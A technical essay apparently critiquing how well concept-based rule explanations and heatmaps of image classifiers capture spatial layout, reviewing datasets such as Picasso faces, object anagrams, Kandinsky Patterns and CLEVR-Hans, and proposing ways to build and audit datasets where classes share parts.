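CoReX's concepts are filters, and we can't make the same prediction for them. The rule "filter 357 is above filter 407" can apply only if both filters passed the relevance threshold. If they usually pass it together when the network accepts the face, and rarely otherwise, the rule would work nearly as well without the word "above". This could happen because CoReX calculates relevance from the network's own output, so the list of relevant filters may be enough to predict that output without their positions.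 CoReX can also learn rules without relations, and one of its main rules for tissue images requires only that a certain filter be present.

The comparison would be easy to run, since CoReX lets users forbid concepts or relations. Finzel and colleagues used this option on another dataset to remove a rule that depended on the border of an image. If they forbade all spatial relations on Picasso and fidelity stayed near 0.986, that would suggest the published rules don't need them. A drop towards 0.5 would be much stronger evidence that the relations matter.

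### Switching off the filters in the rules

Finzel and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence. They masked filters, which means setting their output to zero, and measured how well the network still classified faces. Their measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted images that really are normal faces) with recall (the share of normal faces that the network accepts):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

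First they masked only the filters that had failed the relevance threshold. Then they masked the filters in the rules as well.

| Images | F1 with the low-relevance filters masked | F1 with the rule filters masked too | Rule filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.992 | 0.299 | 44 |
| Test | 0.992 | 0.669 | 31 |

These large drops show that the network depends on at least some of the filters in the rules. They don't support Finzel and colleagues' further conclusion that the spatial constellation of the concepts contributes to the network's performance, because masking a filter removes its whole response, including any information about position. If we switched off the window detectors of the two tower classifiers from earlier, both would stop recognising towers, even though only the one that checks for stacking uses layout.

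The experiment also lacks a control. The rule filters had all passed the relevance threshold and the filters in the first condition had all failed it, so it is hardly surprising that removing the rule filters does more damage. Another 304 filters in the training experiment passed the threshold but appeared in no rule. Masking 44 of those would show whether the filters in the rules matter more than other relevant ones.

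The F1 scores are hard to interpret. A classifier that labels every image in a balanced set a face has a precision of ½ and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.667. The masked network's F1 on the test images is almost the same, at 0.669, so it may have labeled nearly every image a face. But the same F1 could come with any accuracy from about 50% to 75%. On the training images, where the F1 is 0.299, the network labeled at most about 35% of the normal faces as faces.

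Masking may therefore have pushed the network towards "face" in one experiment and towards "not a face" in the other. This can happen even if the network loses no information about layout. For example, if the network gave normal faces outputs around 0.9 and mixed-up faces outputs around 0.1, and masking lowered every output by 0.5, the network would reject every image and recall would be zero. Normal faces would still score higher than mixed-up ones, so AUC, which depends only on the ranking, would not change.

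### When one filter sees the whole face

Even with better controls, treating these filters as parts would be a problem, because one filter can take in most of a face. VGG16's filter sizes and pooling steps give each filter in the last convolutional layer a receptive field 196 pixels wide, and a Picasso image is 224 pixels wide. A filter might respond to a nose only when there are eyes above it. Its heatmap could still be brightest on the nose, and an analyst would probably name it "nose". The concept would then already include the layout, and a rule that places this filter above another one would describe the wrong relation. This problem affects the detectors in the first study less, because for VGG16 they worked on middle layers with much smaller receptive fields.

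More generally, the name given to a unit inside a network may not show which visual properties cause the unit to respond. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) uses logical reasoning to find labels for such units and then checks the labels against new images, but even a label that passes the check identifies only the objects a unit responds to.

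The layers that Finzel and colleagues retrained can also easily use absolute position. After the last pooling step, VGG16 has a seven-by-seven grid of positions for each of its 512 filters, or 25,088 numbers. The first fully connected layer has a separate weight for each number, so it can learn to detect a mouth-like response near the bottom of the grid and a nose-like response above it. That is enough to separate the classes in Picasso. CoReX could still report that one filter's region lies above another's, because this is true of normal faces.

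Rabold's group had already tested relations more directly on a simpler dataset. LIME-Aleph, a method described in Rabold's dissertation, explains a network's decision about one picture of coloured blocks. It swaps two blocks and has the network classify the new picture. If the classification changes, the positions of those blocks mattered, because the picture still contains the same blocks. Rabold notes that this is often impossible in photographs, where moving an object leaves a hole. Picasso avoids this problem because its blank faces have skin where the holes would be. The test still wouldn't distinguish layout from absolute position, because swapping two parts changes both.

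There is little sign that other researchers used Picasso in 2025 or 2026, even for closely related work. *Understanding Deep Representations in CNNs from Concepts to Relations to Rules* (Ferreira dos Santos, 2025) also extracts concepts, relations and rules from convolutional networks, but tests its method on photographs of everyday objects and human actions. It takes candidate relations from a knowledge graph, a database of common-sense facts about how things are connected, rather than from measured positions. Such a method would probably do poorly on Picasso, because general knowledge about noses and mouths is the same for both classes.

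## Choosing another constructed dataset or building one

A classifier has to learn the Picasso task from Picasso images, so it can learn to rely on the fixed slots or the painted skin instead of the layout. Object anagrams avoid this problem because networks trained only on ordinary photographs can classify them. A classifier does have to train on Kandinsky Patterns, but a program draws every shape, so the designer controls each property of the image.

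### Sixteen squares and two animals

Object anagrams are the rearranged-square pictures, such as the wolf and the elephant, from *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. A diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, produced them. At each step, the network uses the current noisy picture and a text prompt to estimate the noise in every pixel, and a program removes a little of that noise.

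The method for making one picture satisfy two prompts comes from Geng, Park and Owens (2023), in *Visual Anagrams*. For an elephant that turns into a wolf, each step works like this:

1. The network estimates the noise in the current picture x, using the prompt "elephant".
2. The program puts the squares of x into a second order, π, and the network estimates the noise in that version, using the prompt "wolf".
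3. The program moves the squares of the second estimate back to their original places, an operation written π⁻¹.
4. The program averages the two estimates and removes some of the averaged noise from x.

With ε for the network's estimate, the average is:

noise = ½ [ε(x, "elephant") + π⁻¹(ε(π(x), "wolf"))]

Every step therefore makes the picture look a little more like an elephant with the squares in the first order and like a wolf with them in the second. The model was trained on pictures with independent noise of equal strength in every pixel, and rearranging the squares preserves this. Geng and colleagues proved that only orthogonal transformations, which include every rearrangement of pixels, preserve these noise statistics.

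They also chose a model that works directly on pixels. Many image generators work on a compressed grid of codes, each standing for a small block of pixels. When a program rotates that grid, the codes move but the contents of each block keep their old orientation, so straight lines break into short strokes.

The averaged formula above is the one to use for generating new anagrams. The corresponding equation in the anagram paper uses the first prompt for both estimates and adds them instead of averaging them. Both differences look like slips. With a single prompt, both pictures would show the same animal.

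The dataset covers nine animals: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. It has 72 pairs, which matches the number of ordered pairs of different animals (9 × 8). All the prompts ask for black paint on a grey background, so fur and colour are little help in identifying the animal. The program cuts each picture, 256 pixels wide, into a four-by-four grid of squares and reassembles them in the second order, so the two pictures contain exactly the same squares.

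The pictures no longer had exactly the same parts when they reached the networks. The researchers cropped each picture to its central 224 pixels, which removes a strip 16 pixels wide from every side. Twelve of the sixteen squares touch the border, and a corner square loses 44% of its area. A square that is in a corner for the elephant and in the middle for the wolf is complete only in the wolf picture. Shrinking the whole picture to 224 pixels would avoid this. One passage in the paper also mentions rotating the pieces, although the formal description only moves them. The images are worth checking for rotation, because a rotated square is a different part for most networks.

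### Recognising both pictures

The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which a network classifies both pictures correctly:

score = (pairs with both pictures right) / (all pairs)

Random guessing among nine animals gets both pictures in a pair right 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81 of the time, or about 1.2%. A classifier that uses only the unordered squares scores zero because it gives both pictures the same answer. It could still get half of the individual pictures right, by answering "wolf" for both pictures in a wolf and elephant pair, which is why the score counts pairs.

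The researchers tested 86 networks without training them on anagrams. They used each network's existing ImageNet outputs and took the highest output for each animal, for example the highest of five outputs for kinds of cat. The table shows a few of the results. The last column converts the published percentages into pairs.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Configural Shape Score | Pairs right, of 72 |
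|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 75.0% | 77.8% | 56 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 84.1% | 61.1% | 44 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 76.4% | 23.6% | 17 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 61.3% | 5.5% | 4 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 55.1% | 1.4% | 1 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 41.4% | 2.8% | 2 |

The first three networks are vision transformers. SigLIP learned to match pictures with captions, DINOv2 learned from pictures without labels, and the supervised ViT-B/16 learned from ImageNet's labels. SigLIP and the supervised network are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but SigLIP solved more than three times as many anagrams, and the difference of 39 pairs out of 72 is far too large to be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the test on 1,440 pairs, the scores of the 86 networks correlated at 0.99 with the original ones.

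Tests of "shape bias" are a poor substitute for anagrams, because a network can classify images by outline rather than texture and still rely on small pieces of outline. These tests record whether a network classifies a picture such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as a cat or an elephant. Three methods that strongly increased shape bias had little or no effect on the Configural Shape Score, and across all networks the two measures shared only about 41% of their variance.

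The BagNets test whether the seams between squares are enough to identify the animals. The squares are 64 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel patch crosses at least one seam in about three quarters of its possible positions. If the seams were enough, the BagNet with 33-pixel patches should have done well, but it solved only four pairs, where guessing would give about one. The seams or the cropped borders may still have helped with those four, because they are the only differences between the pictures that a network averaging small patches can detect.

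The BagNets might also have scored low because they recognise black-paint animals badly in any order, in which case their scores would be little evidence about seams. The researchers note that even low-scoring networks can classify single anagram pictures, but a separate accuracy figure for the BagNets on single pictures would settle the matter.

To estimate human performance, the researchers showed people all 144 pictures for 750 milliseconds each, followed by half a second of visual noise, and asked them to choose among nine icons. The paper plots the human score as a dashed line without giving the number. The highest-scoring networks come close to that line.

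### What makes some networks better at anagrams

Transformers seem to use layout better when they represent the positions of patches relative to one another. The standard supervised ViT-B/16, which adds a learned code for each absolute position in the image, scores 23.6%, while variants that use relative positions score between 38.9% and 52.8%. Attributing this gap to relative positions assumes that the variants differ in nothing else.

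The researchers also limited which patches could exchange information inside DINOv2. The score fell sharply when each patch in a middle layer could exchange information only with patches at most two away, but hardly changed when it could do so only with more distant patches. They concluded that high scores depend on long-range interactions. But DINOv2's patches are 14 pixels wide, so an anagram square is more than four patches across, and many of the "long-range" exchanges happen within one square. The experiment shows that DINOv2 combines information over more than about 28 pixels, but does not show that it combines information from different squares.

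In a follow-up, *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) separated these networks' information about position from their information about content. In high-scoring networks, the positional information stayed intact into deeper layers. This is consistent with the networks using layout, but it doesn't show whether they compute relations between parts or compare the picture with stored templates.

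The appendix to the first paper includes heatmaps from integrated gradients, a method that adds up each pixel's effect on the output as the picture fades in from a blank one. The researchers rearranged DINOv2's heatmaps for anagrams in the same way as the pictures. In a heading, they state that the heatmaps "are not anagrams themselves", which apparently means that a rearranged heatmap doesn't match the heatmap of the other picture. If so, a square's score would depend on where the squares are, and a heatmap could change with the layout even though it can't show which relation mattered. The researchers give example images as evidence but don't measure the mismatch.

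As a control, the comparison also needs both heatmaps to be computed for the same output. If one heatmap explains the output "elephant" and the other explains "wolf", a square can get different scores even from a classifier that ignores layout, because the same brushstroke may count for one animal and against the other. With the same output, such a classifier would give every square the same score in both pictures, and any mismatch would come from the arrangement (or from the cropped borders).

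Anagrams are less suitable for explanations that name parts. The same black curve may be a trunk in one picture and a tail in the other, so the squares have no stable names, and a rule such as "square 3 is above square 7" would mean nothing to most readers. The researchers say the dataset tests whole objects and doesn't directly test how objects are built from parts.

### A rule about a circle and a square

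Kandinsky Patterns are better suited to explanations that name parts. *Kandinsky Patterns* (Müller and Holzinger, 2019) defines a Kandinsky Figure as a square image containing simple shapes that don't overlap or touch the edge. Each has a form, a colour, a size and a position. A Kandinsky Pattern is the set of all figures for which a given statement is true, such as "the figure contains four red triangles". The statement is the ground truth, so a researcher can compare an explanation with the exact rule that defines the class.

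Many such statements concern shape or colour, and a designer who wants to test layout has to choose a rule that doesn't. Suppose every figure contains one red circle, one blue square and two yellow triangles, all equally large. The class depends on this rule:

the red circle is above the blue square

Swapping the circle and the square in any figure that satisfies the rule produces a figure that has the same shapes but violates the rule. Every collection of parts is therefore equally common in both classes, and the parts-only baseline is 50%. The positions always determine the class, so the dataset meets both halves of the condition.

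The absolute position of one shape still gives some information about the layout. Suppose the program draws the heights of the circle and the square independently, with every height equally likely. A circle near the top of the frame is then almost certainly above the square. If the circle's height is u, measured from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, it is above the square with probability u. A classifier that uses only the circle's height does best by guessing the more likely order, so its accuracy at each height is the larger of u and 1 − u, which averages 75% over all heights.

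Placing the two shapes as a pair reduces the leak. The program first fixes a vertical gap d between them, as a fraction of the available height, then decides which shape goes on top, and then puts the pair at a random height. For gaps up to half the available height, the best accuracy from the circle's height alone is:

½ + d / (2(1 − d))

This is about 56% with a gap of one tenth and 62.5% with a gap of one fifth. As with the shifted faces, some leak remains at the ends of the range.

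Müller and Holzinger also describe exposing such shortcuts by collecting the figures on which a simpler hypothesis disagrees with the true rule. A shortcut for the circle task is "the red circle is in the upper half". When the heights are independent, this disagrees with the rule on a quarter of the figures, including those in which both shapes are in the upper half and the square is higher. On a test set made only of these figures, a classifier that uses the shortcut scores 0%, while one that follows the rule scores 100%. The same figures can test an explanation, because a rule surrogate that describes the shortcut will disagree with a correct classifier on all of them.

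The published challenge sets are less useful here than the generator, whose code is also public. In the first challenge, the rule combines arrangement with colour and shape, and the figures outside the pattern have only roughly the same number of objects as those inside it. In the other two, entrants have to work out the rule from examples. Writing a new rule is easier than checking whether both classes in these sets have the same parts.

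### Correct labels from wrong concepts

A classifier can satisfy a rule of this kind while misidentifying the shapes. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) studied classifiers in which a network names the concepts in an image and logical rules then derive the label. Training usually checks only the label. In their driving example, a car must stop for pedestrians and for red lights, so a network that calls every pedestrian a red light still gives the right answer every time. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut.

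One of their tasks is a variant of Kandinsky Patterns. The classifier sees three images with three shapes each and decides whether the third follows the same rule as the first two, for instance "the objects all have the same colour". After initial training on ten red squares, the researchers gave the network the correct concepts for a growing number of other shapes. When they picked these shapes at random, the share of concepts that the network identified correctly levelled off at around 75%. The labels were highly accurate regardless of how well the network identified the concepts.

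The paper's own method trains several networks that agree on the labels but differ on the concepts, and uses their disagreements to choose which shapes a person should label. With 50 of these shape labels, concept accuracy passed 90%. The gap between label accuracy and concept accuracy was wider in a task that involved adding handwritten digits, where the original classifiers got at least 90% of the sums right but only about 43% of the digits.

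These Kandinsky rules concern colour and shape, so the experiment doesn't show that the same thing happens with layout, though it easily could with a symmetric relation. If the rule is "the circle and the square are at the same height", a network that swaps the names "circle" and "square" still labels every image correctly. With "the circle is above the square", the same swap makes every label wrong, as long as the program computes "above" from coordinates. If the network also has to learn what "above" means, it can swap the names, reverse the relation and still label every image correctly.

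A test should therefore use an asymmetric relation and compute it from measured positions. The generator records the form, colour and position of every shape, so a researcher can also check the concepts directly. For example, if a surrogate's rule includes a circle, the researcher can check whether the surrogate's circle detector fires on circles.

### CLEVR-Hans: check the class rules first

CLEVR-Hans looks like a more realistic alternative, because its images are computer renderings of cubes, spheres and cylinders scattered over a surface. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, in *Right for the Right Concept*, made it to study classifiers that learn a misleading cue. There are two versions. These are the class rules of the smaller one, CLEVR-Hans3:

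| Class | Rule | Misleading cue in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always grey |
| 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | None |

None of these rules depends on where an object is. No image satisfies more than one of them, so a list of the objects with their sizes, colours and materials always identifies the class. The parts-only baseline is therefore 100%, but it should be 33% in a test of layout with three equally common classes. CLEVR-Hans7 has seven classes, and some of its rules involve positions, but the paper's main text doesn't list them. Using that version to test layout would require finding the rule for each class and keeping only pairs of classes that contain the same objects.

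The dataset is better suited to testing whether an explanation separates colour from shape. A convolutional network scored 99.6% on validation images with the misleading cues and 70.3% on test images without them. When Stammer and colleagues trained the network to produce heatmaps that focus on the relevant objects, the heatmaps improved, but test accuracy rose only to 70.8%. A highlighted cube doesn't show whether the network used its shape or its grey colour, much as highlighted windows don't show whether it used the way they are stacked.

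### Comparing the constructed datasets

Several simpler designs also give the classes the same parts. Letter composites arrange the same letters differently, and two-object swaps exchange the positions of two objects. Tetromino images contain shapes that are each made of four small squares, and Elements is a configurable set of coloured shapes whose classes can depend on position. Versions of these designs vary, so the table lists what to check before using each one.

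| Dataset | Same in both classes | Different between classes | Part masks | Training needed | Leaks and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso | Two eyes, a nose and a mouth | Which slot holds which feature | Yes, from the portrait labels | Yes | Fixed slots; perhaps visible paint and overlaps |
| Object anagrams | Sixteen squares | Order of the squares | Grid only; no named parts | No | Seams; cropped outer squares |
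| Kandinsky Patterns | Whatever the designer keeps equal | The stated rule | Yes, from the generator | Yes | Absolute position; in published sets, also counts and colours |
| CLEVR-Hans | Nothing by design | Mostly size, shape, colour and material | Yes | Yes | A list of objects reveals the class |
| Letter composites | The letters | Their arrangement | If the generator saves them | Usually | Joins between letters; fixed positions |
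| Two-object swaps | The two objects | Which object is on which side | Depends on the version | Depends on the classifier | Each object's own side of the frame |
| Tetromino images | Four squares per shape | How the squares join | If the generator saves them | Yes | Small patches around the joins; fixed positions |
| Elements, position classes | Shapes and colours | Position in the frame | If the generator saves them | Yes | No relation between parts |
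| Digit bags (Li and Su) | The digits | Whether five key digits lie close together | Coordinates instead | Yes | Separate digits with coordinates, not whole pictures |
| Red and green blocks (Kayhan and van Gemert) | One block of each colour | Left-right order | Yes, by colour | Yes | A deliberate difference in height |
| Pattern pairs (Ricci and colleagues) | The patterns | Side by side or stacked | If the generator saves them | Yes | Unsuitable with same-or-different labels |

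The choice depends mainly on the explanation method. Object anagrams are the natural choice for heatmaps of an existing network, since they require no training and the scores of 86 networks are already known. A researcher could compare heatmaps for SigLIP and the supervised ViT-B/16, which differ greatly in their use of layout. For rule surrogates, Kandinsky Patterns with a purely spatial rule offer the most control, because the correct rule and the position of every part are known exactly. However, a method that does well on their clean, flat shapes may still fail to find noses in photographs. Picasso is more realistic, but for serious use, rebuilding it without the fixed slots would be better than using the original images.

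If the parts touch, the dataset needs to be checked for small patches that reveal the class. A T and an L consist of the same two strokes, so a list of strokes doesn't distinguish them, but a small patch around the join does. Current general-purpose models do well at this task. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) reports that Claude was always right in searches that depend on telling Ts from Ls, and that GPT-5.5 was still 96% accurate with 32 letters in the image. The models could be recognising the joins, so their accuracy isn't strong evidence that they combine separate parts. Leaving gaps between the parts makes the test stricter, because a patch must then be large enough to cover two parts to reveal the layout.

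### Building a dataset by cutting and pasting

A designer who wants realistic parts can cut them out of photographs, as in the Picasso dataset. The procedure below uses faces as an example, but it works for any object whose parts fit in each other's positions.

1. Split the photographs into training, validation and test groups before cutting anything out. Every eye, nose, mouth and blank face then stays in its own group, and the test shows whether the classifier can handle new people. Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou (2026), in *Semantic Apertures*, follow this principle in a benchmark of object outlines that reveal unrelated scenes through a fogged mirror. They made 24 versions of each of 600 photographs and kept all versions of a photograph in the same group. But the mirrors and the scenes recur in every group, so their main test doesn't show how well the results carry over to new ones. For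 faces, the backgrounds need splitting too.

2. Draw a set of parts before choosing a label, and discard any set with a part that doesn't fit every slot. The order matters. Suppose 30% of mouths are too wide for an eye slot, and the program chooses the arrangement first and replaces a mouth only when it doesn't fit. With the eleven wrong arrangements equally likely, wide mouths would appear in 30% of right faces but only about 14% of wrong ones. A classifier that measures the mouth could then reach 58% without using layout. If the program discards wide mouths before it chooses a label, both classes lose them equally.

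3. Use every set of parts in both classes, on the same blank face. This makes the parts-only baseline exactly 50%, whereas random draws only bring it close. It also allows a pair score like the one for anagrams. With two classes, guessing gets both pictures right in 25% of pairs, and a classifier that uses only the parts gets 0%, so the score separates the two. Both members of a pair must stay in the same group.

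4. Cut out and paste every part in both classes, including parts that return to their original place. The same program should fill the holes and blend the edges each time. It should also cover the whole central area of the face with new skin, to avoid the possible paint leak in Picasso.

5. Shift the whole face at random, with the same range for both classes, and make the range large compared with the distance between the features. Suppose a face takes up 120 pixels of a 224-pixel image and its features are 30 pixels apart vertically. It can move through 104 pixels, which sounds like a lot but is only about 3.5 times the spacing. With the eleven wrong arrangements equally likely, the mouth's height alone still gives a balanced accuracy of 70%. Halving the size of the face reduces this to 56%. The face needs to move sideways as well, for the same reason.

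6. Save the name, outline and position of every part, together with the size of the shift and the photographs used. The outlines serve as part masks for checking heatmaps, and the positions show which spatial relations are true in each image. The list of photographs is necessary for realistic margins of error. Ten test portraits can produce thousands of different faces, but these contain only ten noses, so the portraits are a better unit for the calculation than the images.

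7. Make a control set that removes the arrangement and keeps as much else as possible. Vadaei and colleagues cut their outlines into tiles or bands and shuffled them, which preserved the visible area exactly but other geometric properties only approximately. For faces, the program can put the same parts into random slots in both classes and keep the labels. A classifier trained on this set should score about 50% on new faces. A higher score means that something other than the arrangement still reveals the class, such as a difference in blending or in the range of shifts.

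8. Reverse any leak that is impossible to remove in a separate test set. If mouths tend to be lower in right faces, the extra set should contain right faces near the top of the frame and wrong faces near the bottom. Validation images made in the same way as the training images can't reveal this kind of problem, as the near-perfect validation score on CLEVR-Hans demonstrates.

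## Photographs and medical images: when shared parts are assumed

A designer who builds images from a pool of parts can give both classes the same parts, but with photographs someone has to check whether the classes share them. Besides the Picasso dataset, Finzel and colleagues tested CoReX on three pairs of natural classes, which they chose because they expected each pair to share concepts but not spatial relations. They don't report counting the parts in any of these pairs.

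### Teapots and vases

One pair consists of 161 photographs of teapots and 170 of vases from ImageNet. Finzel and colleagues reasoned that both objects can have handles, spouts and painted flowers, and that a bulbous vase can look like a teapot. An explanation might therefore have to include the spout's position relative to the handle.

But few vases have spouts. *PACO* (2023) is a dataset of everyday objects with their parts outlined, and *Going Denser with Open-Vocabulary Part Segmentation* (2023) reprints its part lists. The list for a vase has neck, handle, foot, body and mouth. The list for a kettle, which is close to a teapot, has cable, handle, lid, body, spout and base. Only the handle and body are on both lists. Finzel and colleagues suggest defining a teapot by its handle, the lid on top and a spout at the side. Requiring those three parts, in any position, would exclude nearly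 every vase.

The labels may have made the classes even more different. The photographs were unlabelled, so the researchers used an ordinary VGG16 network's predictions as labels and then retrained VGG16 to separate the two classes. If a teapot's spout was hidden, VGG16 might have labelled the photograph as something else, and the teapot class would then not include it.

CoReX's rules for teapots matched the network on all but one of the 331 images. The exception seems to be a teapot discussed in the paper, which the network recognised and the rules rejected. The filter for "spout" had not passed the relevance threshold for that image, so the best rule could not apply. The rules failed because of a missing part, as we would expect if the classification depended mostly on the presence of a spout.

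### Hair, smiles and gender

Adience is a collection of face photographs taken in everyday conditions, with gender labels. Finzel and colleagues sampled 200 female and 200 male faces from the training images, and the same numbers from the test images. They expected hair location to differ between the classes because of hair length, and noted that such cues are probably biased.

Hair length affects both how much hair is visible and where it appears. A patch beside the jaw might show hair in one photograph and background in another, so a classifier could use small patches, or the total area of hair, without relating the hair to the rest of the face. Beards and make-up would also help the classifier.

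The researchers interpret the largest cluster of female faces as having "eyes above a smiling mouth". Eyes are above the mouth in every upright face, so this relation can't separate the classes. If their interpretation is right, the useful information is the smile, which is a property of one part.

One rule for male faces in the test sample requires filter 259 to be above filter 417 and covers 144 of the 185 images that the network classified as male. Another requires filter 259 to be below filter 417 and covers 25. Together, they accept a face when both filters are relevant, whichever is higher. The published summaries omit whether each filter counted for or against the class, so the two rules may differ in that respect. If they don't, the order of the filters makes almost no difference.

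### Tissue that differs in colour and texture

PathMNIST contains images of stained tissue from the colon. Finzel and colleagues included it for its relevance to medical diagnosis. They trained a ResNet50 network on 25,765 images, of which 12,885 showed cancer and 12,880 came from the eight other tissue types. They learned rules from 250 cancer images and 246 others in the training data.

The eight other types, which the paper calls healthy, are not all healthy tissue. According to the class list in *100,000 histological images of human colorectal cancer and healthy tissue* (2018), the source of PathMNIST, they include fat, mucus, debris, empty background and cancer-associated stroma, the connective tissue around a tumour. If the sample followed the original proportions, only about 10% of the contrast class was normal colon lining, the most natural comparison because the tumour grows from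 it. There is little reason to expect fat or empty background to contain the same parts as a tumour.

The images are also very small. The *PathMNIST* documentation describes shrinking the 224-pixel-wide originals to 28 by 28 pixels, so each pixel covers four micrometres of tissue instead of half a micrometre. A cell nucleus eight micrometres wide is then two pixels wide. At that size, individual cells are hard to see, let alone their arrangement, but average colour and coarse texture survive.

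Colour alone separates the tissue types well. Ignatov and Malivenko (2024), in *NCT-CRC-HE*, trained simple classifiers on the full-sized source images. A classifier using only average red, green and blue values identified the right type out of nine for 53.8% of test images. One using a colour histogram, which records how often each intensity occurs but not where, was right for 82.2% of all test images and 89.5% of tumour images. Ignatov and Malivenko also found that compression strength differed between tissue types. Shrinking the images probably removes most of the compression marks, but it can't remove the difference in colour.

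Standardising the stain colours doesn't solve the problem. Rodrigues, Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Color and Distortion Biases in the NCT-CRC-HE-100K Histopathology Dataset*, compared six ways to do this in a sample of 13,500 images. A classifier that used only colour statistics was 82.3% accurate before standardisation and between 77.3% and 81.3% accurate afterwards. When the images were converted to greyscale, it was still 60.4% accurate using only the distribution of brightness. A neural network trained on the greyscale images was 89.5% accurate, compared with 91.0% in colour. Removing colour therefore leaves many other differences, including texture.

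A separate problem for the rules is that ResNet50 averages each filter in its last convolutional layer over all positions before it computes the class, so moving the filters' responses around within that layer would not change the output. One of CoReX's rules labels tissue as cancerous if filter 1097 is to the bottom right of filter 247, and it covers 213 of the 250 cancer images. The network cannot make that comparison after the averaging. Earlier layers might still use layout to produce each filter's response, but the rule doesn't show how. Another rule, which only requires filter 110 to be present, covers 197 of the 250.

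### Fidelity and masking on the natural images

The table gives CoReX's results for the three pairs. The masking steps are the same as for Picasso.

| Target class and data | Fidelity | F1, low-relevance filters masked | F1, rule filters masked too | Rule filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 10 |
| Vase | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 13 |
| Female, training | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.944 | 10 |
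| Male, training | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 9 |
| Female, test | 0.998 | 0.871 | 0.808 | 10 |
| Male, test | 0.998 | 0.871 | 0.867 | 6 |
| Cancer, training | 1.000 | 0.9873 | 0.9872 | 6 |
| Cancer, test | 0.998 | 0.937 | 0.937 | 7 |

The fidelity figures for Adience's test images look like the strongest, because the network misclassified 57 of those 400 faces. Rules that always gave the true label would have matched the network on only 85.75% of the images, so CoReX's rules must have reproduced nearly all of the network's mistakes. However, as with Picasso, the list of relevant filters may already reveal the network's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

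Popper, the alternative rule learner, reached a fidelity of at least 0.997 on all three natural pairs with rules that used only two or three filters, but it never got above 0.89 on Picasso. This suggests that the natural pairs are easier to separate with a few features. It doesn't prove that parts alone are enough, because those short rules may still contain relations.

Masking the rule concepts mostly had little effect on the network's score. The score didn't change for teapots and vases, and it changed by at most 0.0001 for tissue. The largest drop was 0.063, for female faces in the test data. Finzel and colleagues' conclusion that masking caused high performance drops fits the Picasso dataset much better than these.

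These small drops show that the networks could perform almost as well without the filters in their explanations, not that those filters were irrelevant to the original decisions. In the Adience and teapot experiments, about 500 of VGG16's 512 filters passed the relevance threshold and the rules used at most 13 of them, so the others could easily compensate. The tissue network had even more spare filters, since its training F1 fell only from 0.997 to 0.987 when the researchers masked 1,378 of its 2,048 filters. As with Picasso, the results are not evidence for or against layout.

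### Four bird experts rank the explanations

Finzel and colleagues also asked people whether the explanations were useful. They used photographs from CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 images of 200 bird species, partly because bird experts were easier to recruit than medical ones. They looked for species that were very similar or differed in relational properties, and grouped them in pairs:

- Brewer's and vesper sparrows against song and fox sparrows
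- Brewer's and rusty blackbirds against red-winged and tricolored blackbirds

The networks had test F1 scores between 0.92 and 0.97. Four raters with experience in birdwatching, species identification or bird photography ranked four kinds of explanation by usefulness: heatmaps, verbal rules, a combination of the two, and official species descriptions. They ranked the combined explanations and the official descriptions above heatmaps or rules alone.

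To measure how far the raters agreed, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares their disagreement with the amount expected by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.70 for sparrows, 0.18 for blackbirds and 0.44 overall. This means the raters disagreed about 30% as much as chance would predict for sparrows and 82% as much for blackbirds. On the paper's scale, agreement was moderate for sparrows and low for blackbirds and the whole set. The preference for combined explanations is therefore better supported for sparrows than as a general finding.

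The official descriptions did well even though nobody wrote them to explain the network, and they would have been just as helpful if the network had classified the birds by the colour of the sky. The ranking therefore measures how well an explanation helps a person identify a bird, not whether the explanation is true of the classifier. The combined explanations also contained everything in the heatmaps and the rules, so they may have ranked higher only because they gave more information.

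We also don't know that the species differ in layout. They have the same anatomical parts, but those parts look different from species to species. Male red-winged and tricolored blackbirds have a red shoulder patch that the other two species lack, so colour would be enough to classify many of the photographs.

### An audit for natural pairs

None of these experiments tested beforehand whether the classes had equal parts. Such an audit needs only a sample of images with part annotations and a few small classifiers:

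1. Write one list of parts for both classes, and annotate a random sample from each. The same people should annotate both, with the images mixed together.
2. Train a classifier on which parts are visible and how many there are of each. This estimates the parts-only baseline.
3. Train another classifier on the same information plus the positions of the parts relative to one another, scaled by the size of the object. Leaving out their place in the frame prevents it from learning where photographers tend to put the object.
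4. Train a third classifier on cut-out pictures of the parts, in random order and without positions. This detects parts that have the same name but look different.
5. Test all three on the same new images. Keep the pair only if the classifier with positions clearly beats both of the others.

The table below shows possible results for 400 test images per pair, half from each class. All the figures are invented.

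| Pair (invented results) | Parts present | Parts and positions | Part pictures, no positions | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teapots and vases | 93.5% | 95% | 96% | Discard |
| Towers and bungalows | 58% | 88% | 64% | Keep |
| Antelopes and badgers | 55% | 78% | 97% | Discard |

Suppose a spout is visible in 180 of the 200 teapots and 6 of the 200 vases. Calling everything with a spout a teapot and everything else a vase gets 180 + 194 = 374 of the 400 images right, or 93.5%. Using layout perfectly could add at most 6.5 percentage points, so this pair can't be a sensitive test of layout.

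The gain also needs a margin of error. Let *b* be the number of images that only the classifier with positions gets right, *c* the number that only the parts-only classifier gets right, and *n* the total. Then, approximately:

gain = (b − c) / n

95% margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

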